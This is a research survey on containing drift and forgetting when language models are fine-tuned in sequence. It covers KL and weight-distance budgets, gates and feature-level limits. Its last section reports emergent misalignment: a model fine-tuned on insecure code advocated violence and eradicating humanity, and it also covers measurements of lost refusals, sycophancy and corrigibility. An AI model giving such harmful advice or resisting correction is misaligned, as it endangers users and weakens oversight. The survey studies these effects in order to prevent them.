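u = d · λF_new / (F_old + λF_new)

With λ = 5, as in the paper's experiments, a weight that matters equally to the old and new tasks keeps 5/6 of its change. If changing the weight raises the old tasks' losses 20 times as steeply as the new task's, it keeps only a fifth. The method estimates this steepness from squared gradients and stores a running total, so it needs no old data or trial merges. But it never checks whether the merged model has kept its old abilities.

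Gu and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, not language models. The table gives final accuracy after ten tasks, in per cent, on two image collections:

| Scaling | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 52.6 |
| 1/t for task t | 79.1 | 59.6 |
| One computed factor per task | 78.9 | 59.9 |
| A computed factor for each weight | 80.4 | 61.4 |

Most of the improvement came from shrinking updates on a simple schedule. The single computed factor, taken from an earlier method, did no better than the schedule. Separate factors for each weight added one to two points. The quality of the estimate also mattered. When Gu and colleagues estimated old losses from only the most recent task, accuracy on ImageNet-R fell to 76.2%, lower than with the schedule, which used no estimates.

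Aharon and colleagues ran a small comparison of this kind on a language model. They chose a factor for each of their four adapters from −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, using accuracy on 200 GSM8K training problems. They selected −0.5 for the mathematics adapter and 1 for the others. On the full test, this combination scored 0.672, while halving all four had scored 0.705. Measuring damage therefore did not guarantee a better choice, although a better search might have matched the fixed factor, since they changed one adapter at a time and never tried halving all four during the search.

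### Does drift show which updates to shrink?

A measured factor can beat a fixed one only if the measurement identifies the updates that most need shrinking. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, tracked drift through a training sequence that had no gate. They trained three models of about one billion parameters or fewer on three tasks in turn: classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. After each stage, they measured KL(updated ‖ original) on a fixed reference set held out from training.

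Each cell below gives the KL divergence, followed by average accuracy on all three tasks. The starting accuracies follow from the changes they report.

| Model | Before training | After bank statements | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 / 40% | 3.0 / 52% | 3.7 / 44% | 8.0 / 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 / 43% | 0.5 / 54% | 0.7 / 58% | 3.8 / 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0 / 38% | 0.5 / 52% | 0.4 / 61% | 3.3 / 59% |

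The same ungated procedure left Gemma worse than it started and Qwen 21 points better. The arithmetic task caused the largest rise in KL in every model, whether it came first or last. In the order shown, it also lowered accuracy on arithmetic itself by 11 to 21 points. The training answers contained only the final number, so the models may have learned to skip the working. Skipping it could also explain part of the rise in KL, which Paula and colleagues measured only on the first token of each answer.

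A gate that tested accuracy on earlier tasks would have accepted Qwen's arithmetic update, because the model's average score on those tasks went up. A KL gate with a strict limit would have rejected it, but a few arithmetic questions would have revealed the problem more directly.

Across all models and stages, the correlation between KL and average accuracy was −0.85 in this task order but only −0.29 in the reverse order. Excluding Gemma weakens the stronger correlation to −0.35. Paula and colleagues conclude that KL is useful for monitoring but needs more validation before it is used to set intervention thresholds.

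### When no factor works

Sometimes the damage is too severe for any scaling after training to repair. In *ORBIT*, Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 1B to recommend products from customers' purchase histories. The model lost essentially all of its measured language ability within 2,000 of the 50,000 training steps. They then interpolated between the original and final models, trying a range of factors, but none kept both good recommendations and good language scores. A gate that only rescales the finished update would have failed too, because it can only choose models on the line between those two.

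Verma and colleagues instead intervened during training, averaging the current weights with the original model's whenever the two were more than a set distance apart. This gave a better combination of recommendation and language scores than averaging at fixed intervals, which is evidence that measuring drift can help, although they measured it in weights rather than behaviour.

### A fair trial of a gate

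A fair trial would run the same sequence of tasks in three ways: merging every update in full, merging every update at one fixed factor, and merging each update at a factor set by a gate. The fixed factor should equal the gate's average factor, which was 0.84 for Hoy and Celik's best setting. Otherwise, we would credit the gate for shrinking updates when a constant factor could have shrunk them just as well.

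A stricter control would randomly shuffle the gate's own scaling factors across the updates, including the zeros for rejected updates. This would keep the same set of factors but break the link between each factor and the damage measured for its update. If the gate did no better than the shuffled version, its measurements would have added computation without improving the results.

The trial would also need to test several constant scaling factors, since the best one varies with the tasks. Plotting retention against new learning for each factor would give a curve, and the gate's results would have to lie above it to justify using the gate. The researchers should measure new learning straight after each update and test retention with questions the gate has not used. They should also screen out defective updates first or report them separately.

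A gate probably helps most when updates differ widely in how much harm they do, as the two Mistral adapters did. When they all do similar harm, a constant scaling factor should work about as well.

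## Budgets enforced during training: 25 tasks with two reference models

If no point between the old and new weights is good enough, drift has to be limited while the model trains. In *HERD*, Sun, Nguyen and Vu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on 25 tasks in turn while holding two measures of KL divergence to fixed budgets. It learned the new tasks about as well as an unprotected model and lost about a quarter as much general ability.

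### Two references, two sets of questions

HERD compares the model in training with two reference models, the checkpoint saved after the previous task and the original model. Each comparison uses its own retention questions. The comparison with the checkpoint uses questions from stored examples of earlier tasks, with up to eight examples per task. The comparison with the original model uses 48 general questions set aside before the sequence begins, drawn from GSM8K (mathematical word problems), IFEval (following precise instructions) and Super-NaturalInstructions (a large collection of language tasks).

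For each question, the reference model writes up to 32 tokens of an answer, always choosing the most likely token. Both models then give every token in the vocabulary a probability at each of those n positions:

drift on one question = (1/n) · Σ KL(reference ‖ updated) at each position

HERD averages this over each group of questions (one earlier task or source of general questions) and uses the highest group average. A mean over all questions could hide a collapse on a single task. In one plain sequential run, correct answers to 100 science questions fell from 94 to 15 partway through the sequence, which would barely have changed such a mean.

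Unlike the Hoy–Celik gate, this measure uses all the token probabilities, so a single unlikely token cannot distort it, and it is computed on fixed text, so the updated model does not have to generate any. Both budgets are 0.05 nats (about 0.07 bits) per token, roughly a seventh to a tenth of the gate's KL budgets. The comparison is approximate because the gate's KL divergence puts the updated model first and HERD's puts the reference first.

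The choice of inputs also matters. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* points out that the usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning covers only inputs from the current task, while forgetting happens on earlier tasks. In its experiments with models that process images and text, this penalty slowed learning without reducing forgetting. Its theoretical bound on forgetting requires the divergence to be measured on text that the old model generated for old inputs, with the old model as the first argument. HERD's measure is close to this, but it covers only the start of each answer and uses the most likely tokens instead of random samples, so the bound does not strictly apply.

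Neither reference model would be enough alone. The original model had not learned the new tasks, so staying close to it cannot preserve them. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found this in reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a penalty for moving away from the initial model reduced what the model learned, yet the model still lost more of its newly acquired abilities than one that replayed its own successful answers. The previous checkpoint has learned the earlier tasks, but it changes after every task, so many small permitted changes can add up.

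Using separate questions also keeps earlier intended changes from counting against the next update, because HERD compares the model with the original only on general questions, whose answers the new tasks should not change.

### A multiplier that follows the drift

HERD adds both measures to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + (λ₁/0.05) · drift from checkpoint + (λ₂/0.05) · drift from original

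The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ start at zero. At each update, HERD measures both drifts, changes the weights using the current multipliers, then adjusts each multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + 0.5 · min(1, drift/0.05 − 1))

A multiplier therefore grows by at most 0.5 per update while its budget is exceeded, and shrinks otherwise. In one run, drift from the original model rose to 0.192 in a single update during the first task. The multiplier rose to 2.5, which must have taken at least five updates, and the drift was back below 0.05 before the task ended.

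The invented sequence below starts with the same jump:

| Update | Drift measured | Multiplier used | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| 6 | 0.055 | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| 7 | 0.040 | 1.85 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.030 | 1.75 | 1.55 |

At update 2 the drift is almost four times the budget, but the multiplier is still zero, so nothing pulls the model back until update 3. The multiplier also stays well above zero after the drift falls back within the budget. If the drift stayed at 0.03, the multiplier would keep pulling the model back for another eight updates, a quarter of the 32 HERD runs on each task.

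Drift can therefore exceed the budget during a task. Drift from the checkpoint did so in nine of the 25 tasks, peaking at 0.168, and drift from the original model did so in 11, peaking at 0.324. By the end of each task, the averages over three runs were within budget. HERD measures the final drift but merges the adapter whatever the result, and one run finished a task at 0.051. A developer could use this measurement to reject or retrain any update that ends over budget.

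### Learning from a better-informed copy

The task loss is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to match another's probabilities. The teacher is the previous checkpoint, which receives the correct answer and short instructions for the task. The student has the same weights plus a new LoRA adapter, and receives only the question. Training minimises KL(teacher ‖ student) at every position of the correct answer. Because the teacher is a version of the student, learning from it should require less change than learning from the answer's text alone.

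The original model writes the instructions, which Sun and colleagues call a skill, from up to 16 examples and up to four of the current model's mistakes. HERD keeps the instructions only if they make the correct answers more likely on average. It also stores the examples that the updated model still predicts worst, and draws the next task's retention questions from them. The deployed model uses neither the instructions nor the stored examples.

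### Results on 25 tasks

The sequence began with the eight tasks of TRACE, a standard benchmark whose tasks include classifying central bank statements, summarising meetings and completing code. Sun and colleagues added 17 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. Each task had 500 training and 100 test examples. They also tested general ability with 200 questions in each of five categories: knowledge, mathematics, common sense, instruction following and multilingual understanding.

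The results below are averages over three runs. Forgetting is the average loss between learning a task and the end of the sequence, with improvements counted as zero.

| Method | Just after learning | Final average | Forgetting | General ability, points | Worst category, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential LoRA | 0.715 | 0.694 | 0.025 | −24.0 | −66.5 |
| Replay | 0.711 | 0.699 | 0.020 | −23.8 | −67.5 |
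| MoRAM | 0.701 | 0.693 | 0.019 | −20.0 | −65.0 |
| HERD | 0.713 | 0.706 | 0.010 | −6.3 | −13.0 |

The replay method trained on stored examples with the same token limit as HERD's memory, and MoRAM gave each task its own small added modules. The original model averaged 0.419 on the 25 tasks.

HERD's advantage on the new tasks is small. Its final average was 1.2 points above sequential LoRA's (95% interval 0.4 to 2.1), and its lead over replay could be due to chance. The forgetting score ignores gains, which makes HERD's advantage look larger. Backward transfer, which counts gains and losses, was −0.007 for HERD, −0.013 for replay and −0.009 for MoRAM. HERD's difference from replay is not distinguishable from zero, and neither is its difference from MoRAM.

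The difference in general ability is much larger. Sequential LoRA's mathematics score fell from 0.89 to 0.18 within four tasks, and its instruction-following score fell from 0.82 to 0.33. The first two tasks had taught the model to answer with a single letter, and it began to answer word problems with just a number and no working. HERD's limit on drift from the original model works against this habit, because an answer that skips the working starts differently from the original model's answer.

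HERD was also most likely to do well here, because the unprotected models lost most of their general ability on GSM8K and IFEval, and HERD's general retention questions include other examples from those two benchmarks. The results do not show how well HERD would protect a vulnerable ability that had no retention questions. However, replay also reserved a quarter of its memory for general examples, and that did not prevent the collapse.

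Some forgetting was temporary. After the twelfth task, which involved free-text summaries, sequential LoRA's accuracy on central bank statements fell to 5%. The model answered "dovish" or "hawkish" instead of giving the required letter, and would have scored 82% if those words had been converted to letters. Accuracy recovered to 76% by the sixteenth task. In the HERD runs, the same task raised drift relative to the checkpoint to between 0.114 and 0.136, the multiplier responded, and accuracy stayed between 75% and 80%. Much of the difference had disappeared by the end of the sequence, but anyone using the model in the meantime would have noticed it.

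HERD added little to training time, taking 10,723 seconds in total compared with 10,463 for sequential LoRA. The budgets were inactive for much of the training. The multiplier for the checkpoint stayed at zero throughout 12 of the 25 tasks, and after the twelfth task the other multiplier was active in at most 12% of any task's updates.

### What each reference protects

Sun and colleagues removed parts of HERD one at a time and ran each version once. Without the checkpoint reference, forgetting rose from 0.010 to 0.030, while general ability hardly changed. Without the original-model reference, drift from the original grew from 0.104 after four tasks to 0.212 after 25, which is over four times the budget. The mathematics score fell from the original model's 0.885 to 0.395, while the full method kept it at 0.823.

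Removing the original-model reference changed the final average on the 25 tasks by only 0.002. The limit based on this reference helped general ability the most, and it did not measurably reduce learning, probably because it applied to questions unrelated to the new tasks. Without either reference, forgetting rose to 0.044, higher than for sequential LoRA, so distillation alone did not keep the model stable.

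Choosing the stored examples at random doubled forgetting to 0.020, although drift from the checkpoint still finished within budget, at 0.034. Random examples are mostly ones the model already predicts well, and staying close to the old answers on those does less to protect the harder ones.

#### A tighter or looser budget

Sun and colleagues also varied the budget for drift from the checkpoint. The rows for 0.02 and 0.1 are single runs:

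| Budget | Final drift from checkpoint | Just after learning | Final average | Forgetting | Worst general category, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.695 | 0.691 | 0.005 | −8.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.713 | 0.706 | 0.010 | −13.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.717 | 0.699 | 0.021 | −16.0 |

The strictest budget reduced the score on newly learned tasks by 1.8 points, and the loosest doubled forgetting. Both changes exceed three standard deviations of the full method's results across runs, the rough scale Sun and colleagues suggest for judging such changes. The differences in final average do not exceed three standard deviations, so this experiment cannot show which budget is best overall. It does show that changing the budget shifts the trade-off between learning and forgetting in the expected direction. Tightening the Hoy–Celik gate's KL budget did not clearly do this. Sun and colleagues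 did not vary the budget for drift from the original model.

### Within budget, with large losses

One test replaced distillation with ordinary SFT on the correct answers and kept both budgets. The final drifts were 0.047 and 0.048, both within the limits, and the drift from the original model was almost the same as the full method's 0.041. Yet general ability fell by 12.3 points, about twice as much as with distillation, and the worst category lost 32 points instead of 13.

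A model can meet a budget on a chosen set of questions and still lose a great deal elsewhere. Sun and colleagues suggest that distillation limits changes that the retention questions don't detect. This is plausible, because the SFT model had to satisfy the same budgets and differed only in what it learned from. The exact size of the gap is uncertain with only one run, but it is several times larger than the variation between runs of the full method.

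Even the full method had such losses, and Sun and colleagues trace them to gaps in what the budgets measure. One gap arose because some earlier tasks dropped out of the memory. Once the model predicts a task's examples well, harder examples replace them, and the task loses its retention questions. By the end, nine or ten of the 24 earlier tasks had none left. One of these tasks required copying the sentence that supports a given answer. Its score fell from 0.83 to 0.52 in one run but stayed above 0.90 in the other two. Sun and colleagues propose keeping a minimum number of questions for every task.

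Another gap was that the budget covered only the first 32 tokens of each answer, and a limit on the opening cannot detect that an answer ends too soon. On 17 instruction-following questions that set a minimum length, HERD's answers began like the original model's but stopped at around 232 to 258 words, compared with 499 for the original. HERD's pass rate on these questions fell from between 71% and 76% after four tasks to between 18% and 24% at the end, while the original model's was 94%.

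Averaging over tokens is also a weakness, because it can hide a large change at one position. Suppose the original model starts its answer to every word problem with the same token, with probability 0.99, while the updated model gives that token a probability of 0.25 and a bare number 0.75. The divergence at that position is about 1.32 nats. HERD then scores the remaining positions on the original model's text, as if the updated model had started the same way. If the two models agree from there on, the average over 32 tokens is 0.041 nats, and the update is within budget even though most of the updated model's answers would now show no working.

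Similarly, by the end of the experiment, two of the three runs answered 44 and 60 of the 200 word problems with a bare number, although average drift was within the limit. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 83%, so most of those problems were apparently easy enough to solve without written working. A separate limit on the first few tokens would catch this change. The budget on average drift is far stricter for tasks with one-letter answers, because there are no later tokens to lower the average.

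### Fixed penalties, targets and budgets

Most attempts to limit drift use a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient. The penalty's effect depends on the size of the task loss. In HERD's sequence, the distillation loss at the first update was above 2.5 nats per token on some tasks and below 0.25 on others, so the same coefficient would have been much stronger relative to the loss on some tasks than on others. A given budget in nats allows the same divergence on every task.

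*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on financial questions and on science using a fixed penalty, with coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Weak penalties left forgetting almost unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce learning without restoring old abilities. However, this penalty applied to answers in the training data, while HERD's limits apply to retention questions. HERD's tests do not include a fixed penalty on retention questions, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from the adaptive multiplier and how much from better inputs.

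Other methods adjust the coefficient to keep divergence near a target. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) did this because the same coefficient produced different amounts of drift in models of different sizes. Its controller held KL near 0.15, and the median coefficient for one eight-billion-parameter model ranged from 0.09 to 0.20 across settings. *Pixelis* (2026) used a similar controller to keep KL between 0.10 and 0.20, raising the coefficient when divergence was above the midpoint and lowering it when below.

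A target is useful for comparing models at equal drift, but it has a drawback for retention, because less drift is never a problem if the model learns the task equally well. The *Pixelis* controller does not push the model away from its reference, but its coefficient never falls below 0.001, so some penalty always remains, whereas HERD's multipliers can fall to zero.

Adaptive multipliers are older than these methods. *Primal Dual Continual Learning* (2023) gave each earlier task its own tolerance for forgetting and showed that the tolerances have to match how similar the tasks are. If the best models for two tasks are too far apart, no single model can satisfy strict limits on both. A multiplier like HERD's would then keep growing and hold back learning without ever bringing the drift within budget. A multiplier that stays high for a whole task may therefore be a sign that the budget is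 unrealistic.

### A budget on weight distance

Measuring KL requires retention questions, but measuring the distance between two sets of weights does not. The STABLE optimiser of Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), which shares only its name with Hoy and Celik's gate, limits the distance ρ between the current trainable weights and those saved after the previous task. It adds λρ² to the loss, which pulls the weights back towards the saved ones with a force proportional to both the multiplier λ and the distance.

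For a budget τ, the multiplier follows these rules:

- If ρ is more than 5% above τ, λ rises by 0.03 times the sum of the current excess in squared distance and the average excess so far in this task.
- If ρ is more than 5% below τ, λ is multiplied by (ρ²/(0.95τ)²)^0.03.
- Otherwise, λ stays the same.

At half the permitted distance, the second rule shrinks the multiplier by about 4% per update, so the multiplier halves in about 18 updates. The budget comes from the first task, which the optimiser trains without a limit. The budget is roughly the distance 100 updates of fairly typical size would cover if their directions were unrelated.

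#### A guarantee for classifiers

Li and colleagues prove a simple bound for image classifiers. The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. Assume that moving the weights by a distance ρ changes every class score by at most Cρ. The correct score can then fall by Cρ while a rival rises by Cρ, which gives

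loss of margin ≤ 2Cρ

If C is 0.5 and the budget is 0.2, for instance, every example with a margin above 0.2 keeps its correct prediction while the distance is within budget. This is more specific than a limit on average divergence, because it protects individual examples. But C is not known in advance, so Li and colleagues estimated it from measurements at the end of each training epoch. The resulting bound held at other points during training. The guarantee also covers only the distance from the latest checkpoint, which changes after every task.

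They report correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between margin loss and forgetting. This is weaker support for limiting weight distance than it may seem, because a prediction becomes wrong exactly when its margin falls below zero, so margin loss and forgetting are almost bound to rise together. In Shenfeld and colleagues' toy experiment, measures of weight change predicted forgetting much less well than KL did.

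#### One hundred tasks

The main test split the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic and otherwise unusual images, into 100 tasks of two classes each. A LoRA adapter on a frozen image model was trained on these tasks and tested on all the classes at the end. Accuracy was 73.1% with the drift limit and 0.7%, close to chance, with Adam, the ordinary optimiser. Training on all the classes together gave 79.9%.

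The two runs also used different batch sizes, 24 with the limit and 128 without. On CIFAR-100, another image collection, both used 128, and the difference was just as clear. After 50 tasks, accuracy was 88.8% with the limit and 1.3% without. Plain LoRA is a very weak comparison, though. InfLoRA, a specialised method for learning tasks in sequence, reached 72.5% on ImageNet-R, less than a point below the run with the drift limit. The weight budget achieves similar accuracy but with far fewer trainable parameters and no stored examples.

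Li and colleagues also combined their optimiser with replay of 2,000 stored images, which raised accuracy on ImageNet-R to 75.8%, compared with 62.9% for replay with Adam. Limiting weight changes and replaying old data therefore seem to complement each other in this test.

### Soft and hard limits

The same paper compares three ways to hold the weights near the previous checkpoint. The fixed pull uses a constant multiplier. The hard limit moves the weights back to the edge of the permitted region whenever an update takes them outside it. Li and colleagues tried six strengths for the fixed pull and eight budgets for the hard limit, on 50 tasks from ImageNet-A, a collection of images that classifiers often get wrong. The table gives the best result for each:

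| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.3% | 58.4 |
| Hard limit | 54.6% | 21.1 |
| Fixed pull | 56.4% | 11.1 |
| Adaptive multiplier | 62.3% | 12.1 |

The fixed pull prevented forgetting as well as the adaptive multiplier did, so its lower accuracy must come mainly from learning less. The strength that worked best here also transferred badly to ImageNet-R, where it gave only 38.8%, compared with 73.1% for the adaptive multiplier, which needed no retuning.

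The reason the hard limit did worse is less clear. The adaptive multiplier acts as a soft limit, so the weights can exceed the budget early in a task and return within it later, which may help the model find a better solution. It also pulls the weights well inside the boundary. In one ImageNet-R run with a budget of 0.203, they finished the three tasks examined at distances of 0.08 to 0.10. A hard limit exerts no pull inside the boundary, so the weights can stay at the maximum distance.

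Accuracy under the hard limit was also very sensitive to the limit's size, falling from 54.6% at a budget of 0.03 to 22.6% at 0.06. A finer search might have found a somewhat better setting. These experiments support a soft limit on weight distance in image classifiers, but they do not establish whether a soft limit is better for KL budgets in language models, where HERD's tests include no hard limit.

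### Budgets for individual features

A third option is to limit changes in a model's internal features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gave each protected feature its own drift budget, because an average over thousands of features could stay small while a few changed drastically.

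They also set a minimum change for the features that the new task uses. Without it, a model could satisfy every budget by learning nothing. If d is a feature's average change and ε its budget, the penalty for exceeding the budget is proportional to

max(0, d − ε)²

This is equivalent to a multiplier that is zero within the budget and grows in proportion to the excess. Unlike HERD's multiplier, it depends only on the current excess, so it returns to zero as soon as the feature is back within budget. However, training can settle slightly above the budget, where the benefit to the new task balances the penalty. A multiplier that accumulates would keep growing there. Ning and colleagues chose the simpler rule because training up to two extra multipliers for each of 16,384 features is often unstable.

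One version of their method stores internal activations for 200 examples from each earlier task and limits how far every feature may move on them. The other stores no earlier data. It limits changes in features that the new task does not use, measured on the new task's own examples. Ning and colleagues tested both with Gemma-2 9B on TRACE's eight tasks and on ten biomedical tasks:

| Method | TRACE, final average | Biomedical, final average |
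|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.379 | 0.482 |
| Penalty on important weights | 0.524 | 0.477 |
| Feature budgets, no stored data | 0.539 | 0.501 |
| Feature budgets, stored activations | 0.559 | 0.620 |
| *SAE-FD* | 0.565 | 0.519 |

*SAE-FD* (2026) also stores activations, but it penalises all feature drift and has no budget. On TRACE, the difference in accuracy between the two methods was within the variation between runs, so allowing some drift without penalty did not measurably improve accuracy. It did improve accuracy on the biomedical tasks, although Ning and colleagues had not tuned *SAE-FD* for them. Their method also took about a third as long per training step as *SAE-FD*.

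The penalty on important weights in the table is elastic weight consolidation, a standard method that penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to its estimated importance for earlier tasks. Ning and colleagues suggest that its results are weaker because a single weight usually serves many unrelated features, so protecting the weights one task needs also restricts other tasks. By their measure, protecting one TRACE task's weights constrained another task's features 91% as strongly as its own, compared with 43% under feature protection. The same problem would affect a budget on total weight distance, which treats all trainable weights alike.

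Requiring a minimum change also helped. In single TRACE runs of the version without stored data, the final average was 0.351 without protection, 0.480 with drift budgets alone and 0.538 with both requirements. To set the drift budget, Ning and colleagues first fine-tuned the model without limits on one task, then took the 90th percentile of the drift in the features they wanted to protect. Tightening the budget to the 80th percentile made training unstable and reduced the final average to 0.420, a result they reproduced with a second random seed.

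## Divergence limits and alignment: refusal, honesty and other behaviours

Fine-tuning can leave a model's skills intact but change its behaviour, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or agrees with users who are wrong. The divergence measures used to limit forgetting could also limit these changes. So far, however, researchers have mostly tested KL penalties within single fine-tuning runs rather than gates applied over a sequence of updates, so their results provide only indirect evidence about gates.

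### Fifteen aspects of alignment

Elcock and colleagues made the broadest measurements, testing 15 aspects of behaviour in four models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. These included refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the evidence) and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). Scores moved up or down by an average of 4.96 percentage points after SFT on mathematics or code, and by 1.53 points after reinforcement learning. The largest changes under SFT were a fall of 26 points and a rise of 18.

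Reinforcement learning generally moves a model less in KL than SFT does, so this difference is not surprising. The set-up also favoured reinforcement learning, because SFT used learning rates two to four times as high and the reinforcement learning runs included a small KL penalty. Gentler SFT might have narrowed the gap, as it did for forgetting in the experiments of Joshi and colleagues. Each result also comes from a single training run.

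Elcock and colleagues then added a penalty on KL(updated ‖ original) to SFT for two of the models. They classified 112 results (28 measures for each combination of model and task) using a statistical test with a margin of five points:

| Penalty coefficient | Average change, points | Shifted | Equivalent to original | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
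| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The weakest penalty made little difference. The strongest halved the average change, but 13 measures still shifted and some improvements were undone. A developer who wants to keep those improvements needs a measure that counts only losses, such as a drop in refusals of dangerous requests.

Even deciding what counts as a loss can be difficult. Elcock and colleagues describe corrigibility as willingness to accept correction, but in their table of benchmarks they mark a lower rate of accepting modification as better. In the tests for corrigibility, power-seeking and similar traits, the model also chooses between two written options, so the results measure stated preferences, which may differ from what the model does when carrying out a task.

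Stopping training early would probably not avoid the problem. One model trained on mathematics had lost 7.4 points on instruction following by the first checkpoint tested, and 11.8 by the end. Some other scores fell and later recovered, but the models' internal representations kept moving away from the original. A budget based on test scores would therefore not reflect this continuing drift, whereas a budget on internal features would. For seven traits, Elcock and colleagues compared changes in behaviour with changes in how clearly the model's activations separated examples of the trait from counterexamples. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.95 in absolute value, so internal measurements may usefully supplement output tests.

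### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour broadly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour outside the fine-tuning domain that is not due to a loss of capability. In the first demonstration, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o solely on code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model suggested violence as a quick way to make money and advocated eradicating humanity.

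Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared ways to prevent this during training. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, with 5,400 examples in each set. One defence was a KL penalty computed on those examples. Another mixed in ordinary instruction data amounting to 5% of the training set. A refined version of mixing left out refusals and used ordinary examples that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than the original model did.

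A language model graded the answers. The table gives percentages averaged over the four training sets:

| Defence | Harmful answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions | Harmful answers, trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty, 0.03 | 10.7 | 3.7 | 34.4 |
| KL penalty, 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 19.3 |
| KL penalty, 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary data, random | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
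| Ordinary data, selected | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

Kaczér and colleagues use the last column to test whether a defence still lets the model learn an unusual behaviour in the domain where it is trained to show it, though few developers would want the behaviour used here, giving harmful advice, in any domain. Mixing did better than the KL penalty on this test. A KL penalty of 0.1 prevented about 90% of the harmful answers to general questions but also nearly halved what the model learned in the trained domain. The penalty was much better than mixing at keeping answers coherent.

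The penalty's effect differed greatly between training sets, which the averages don't show. For insecure code, a penalty of 0.03 reduced harmful general answers from 4.0% to 0.5% with almost no effect on the code. For legal advice, the same penalty only reduced them from 25.3% to 18.4%. Raising it to 0.1 reduced them to 3.0%, but harmful legal answers, which the training was meant to teach, also fell from 22.7% to 9.2%. Most general questions are requests for advice or opinions, so it may be harder for a model to treat them differently from legal questions than from programming tasks.

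The ranking also depends on the model. With a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the KL penalty resulted in fewer harmful general answers than the selected data on three of the four training sets. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that misalignment returns after a little further training without the penalty. If this holds generally, using the penalty in one update of a sequence does not protect the model in the next, and a developer would have to apply it in every update or test the model's behaviour after each one.

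### The cost on harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues measured how much a KL penalty hindered learning on three harmless tasks, with very different results. The first was algebra with altered rules, such as swapping the meanings of + and ×. After ordinary SFT, the model solved 30 to 38% of problems under three sets of altered rules. With a penalty of 0.1, it solved 0 to 1%, no more than before training. Under the usual rules, the penalised model solved 48% and the unpenalised one 37%.

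Learning an unlikely answer always increases divergence, but a total failure to learn is surprising. Raising a correct token's probability from 0.001 to 1 lowers the ordinary loss by 6.9 nats and adds only a tenth of that to the penalty. The model should therefore have learned the answers, unless the two terms were scaled differently or the single pass through the data was too short.

The second task was answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The penalty did no harm on this task. The model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without it, and scores from ordinary training varied by only about 0.7 points between runs. The answers appear in the passages, so the task may mostly require copying, which the original model could already do.

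The third was reinforcement learning on mathematical word problems with a three-billion-parameter model. Without a penalty, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. With coefficients of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, it reached 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%, so the strongest penalty left the model worse than before training. The 0.1 coefficient lowered final accuracy by three points, which many developers would accept to better preserve the model's behaviour.

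### Penalising divergence on alignment data

Kaczér and colleagues computed KL on the same text the model was supposed to learn from, so the penalty directly opposed the intended change. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues) computed it on a separate set of about 300 examples of good conduct. Like the retention questions in HERD, these examples let the developer limit drift on some inputs while the model changes on others.

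Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to stop the harm from spreading to other subjects. Adding 300 examples to the training data for this purpose did not help, and general alignment even fell slightly. Giving those examples more weight helped, but the model learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty and a method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers gave the best combinations of general alignment and medical-task learning, although every method still involved a trade-off between them.

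This appears to contradict Kaczér and colleagues, who found mixing very effective with about 270 added examples. The most likely explanation is that their examples came from a large and varied collection, while Azarbal and colleagues had only 221 distinct examples in their main set. Mixing worked better when Azarbal and colleagues used a more varied set.

One reader of *Selective Generalization* asked why training on the examples and penalising KL on them gave such different results, since the two should have much the same effect if the original model wrote the examples. The identity that Marek and colleagues use supports this reasoning. The gap may have arisen because someone else wrote the examples, so training on them pulled the model towards a different style as well as towards good conduct. Kaczér and colleagues partly tested this explanation by having the original model rewrite the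 answers in their randomly chosen data. Incoherent answers fell from 18.5% to 14.5%, which is still far higher than with a KL penalty, so authorship seems to explain some of the gap but not all of it.

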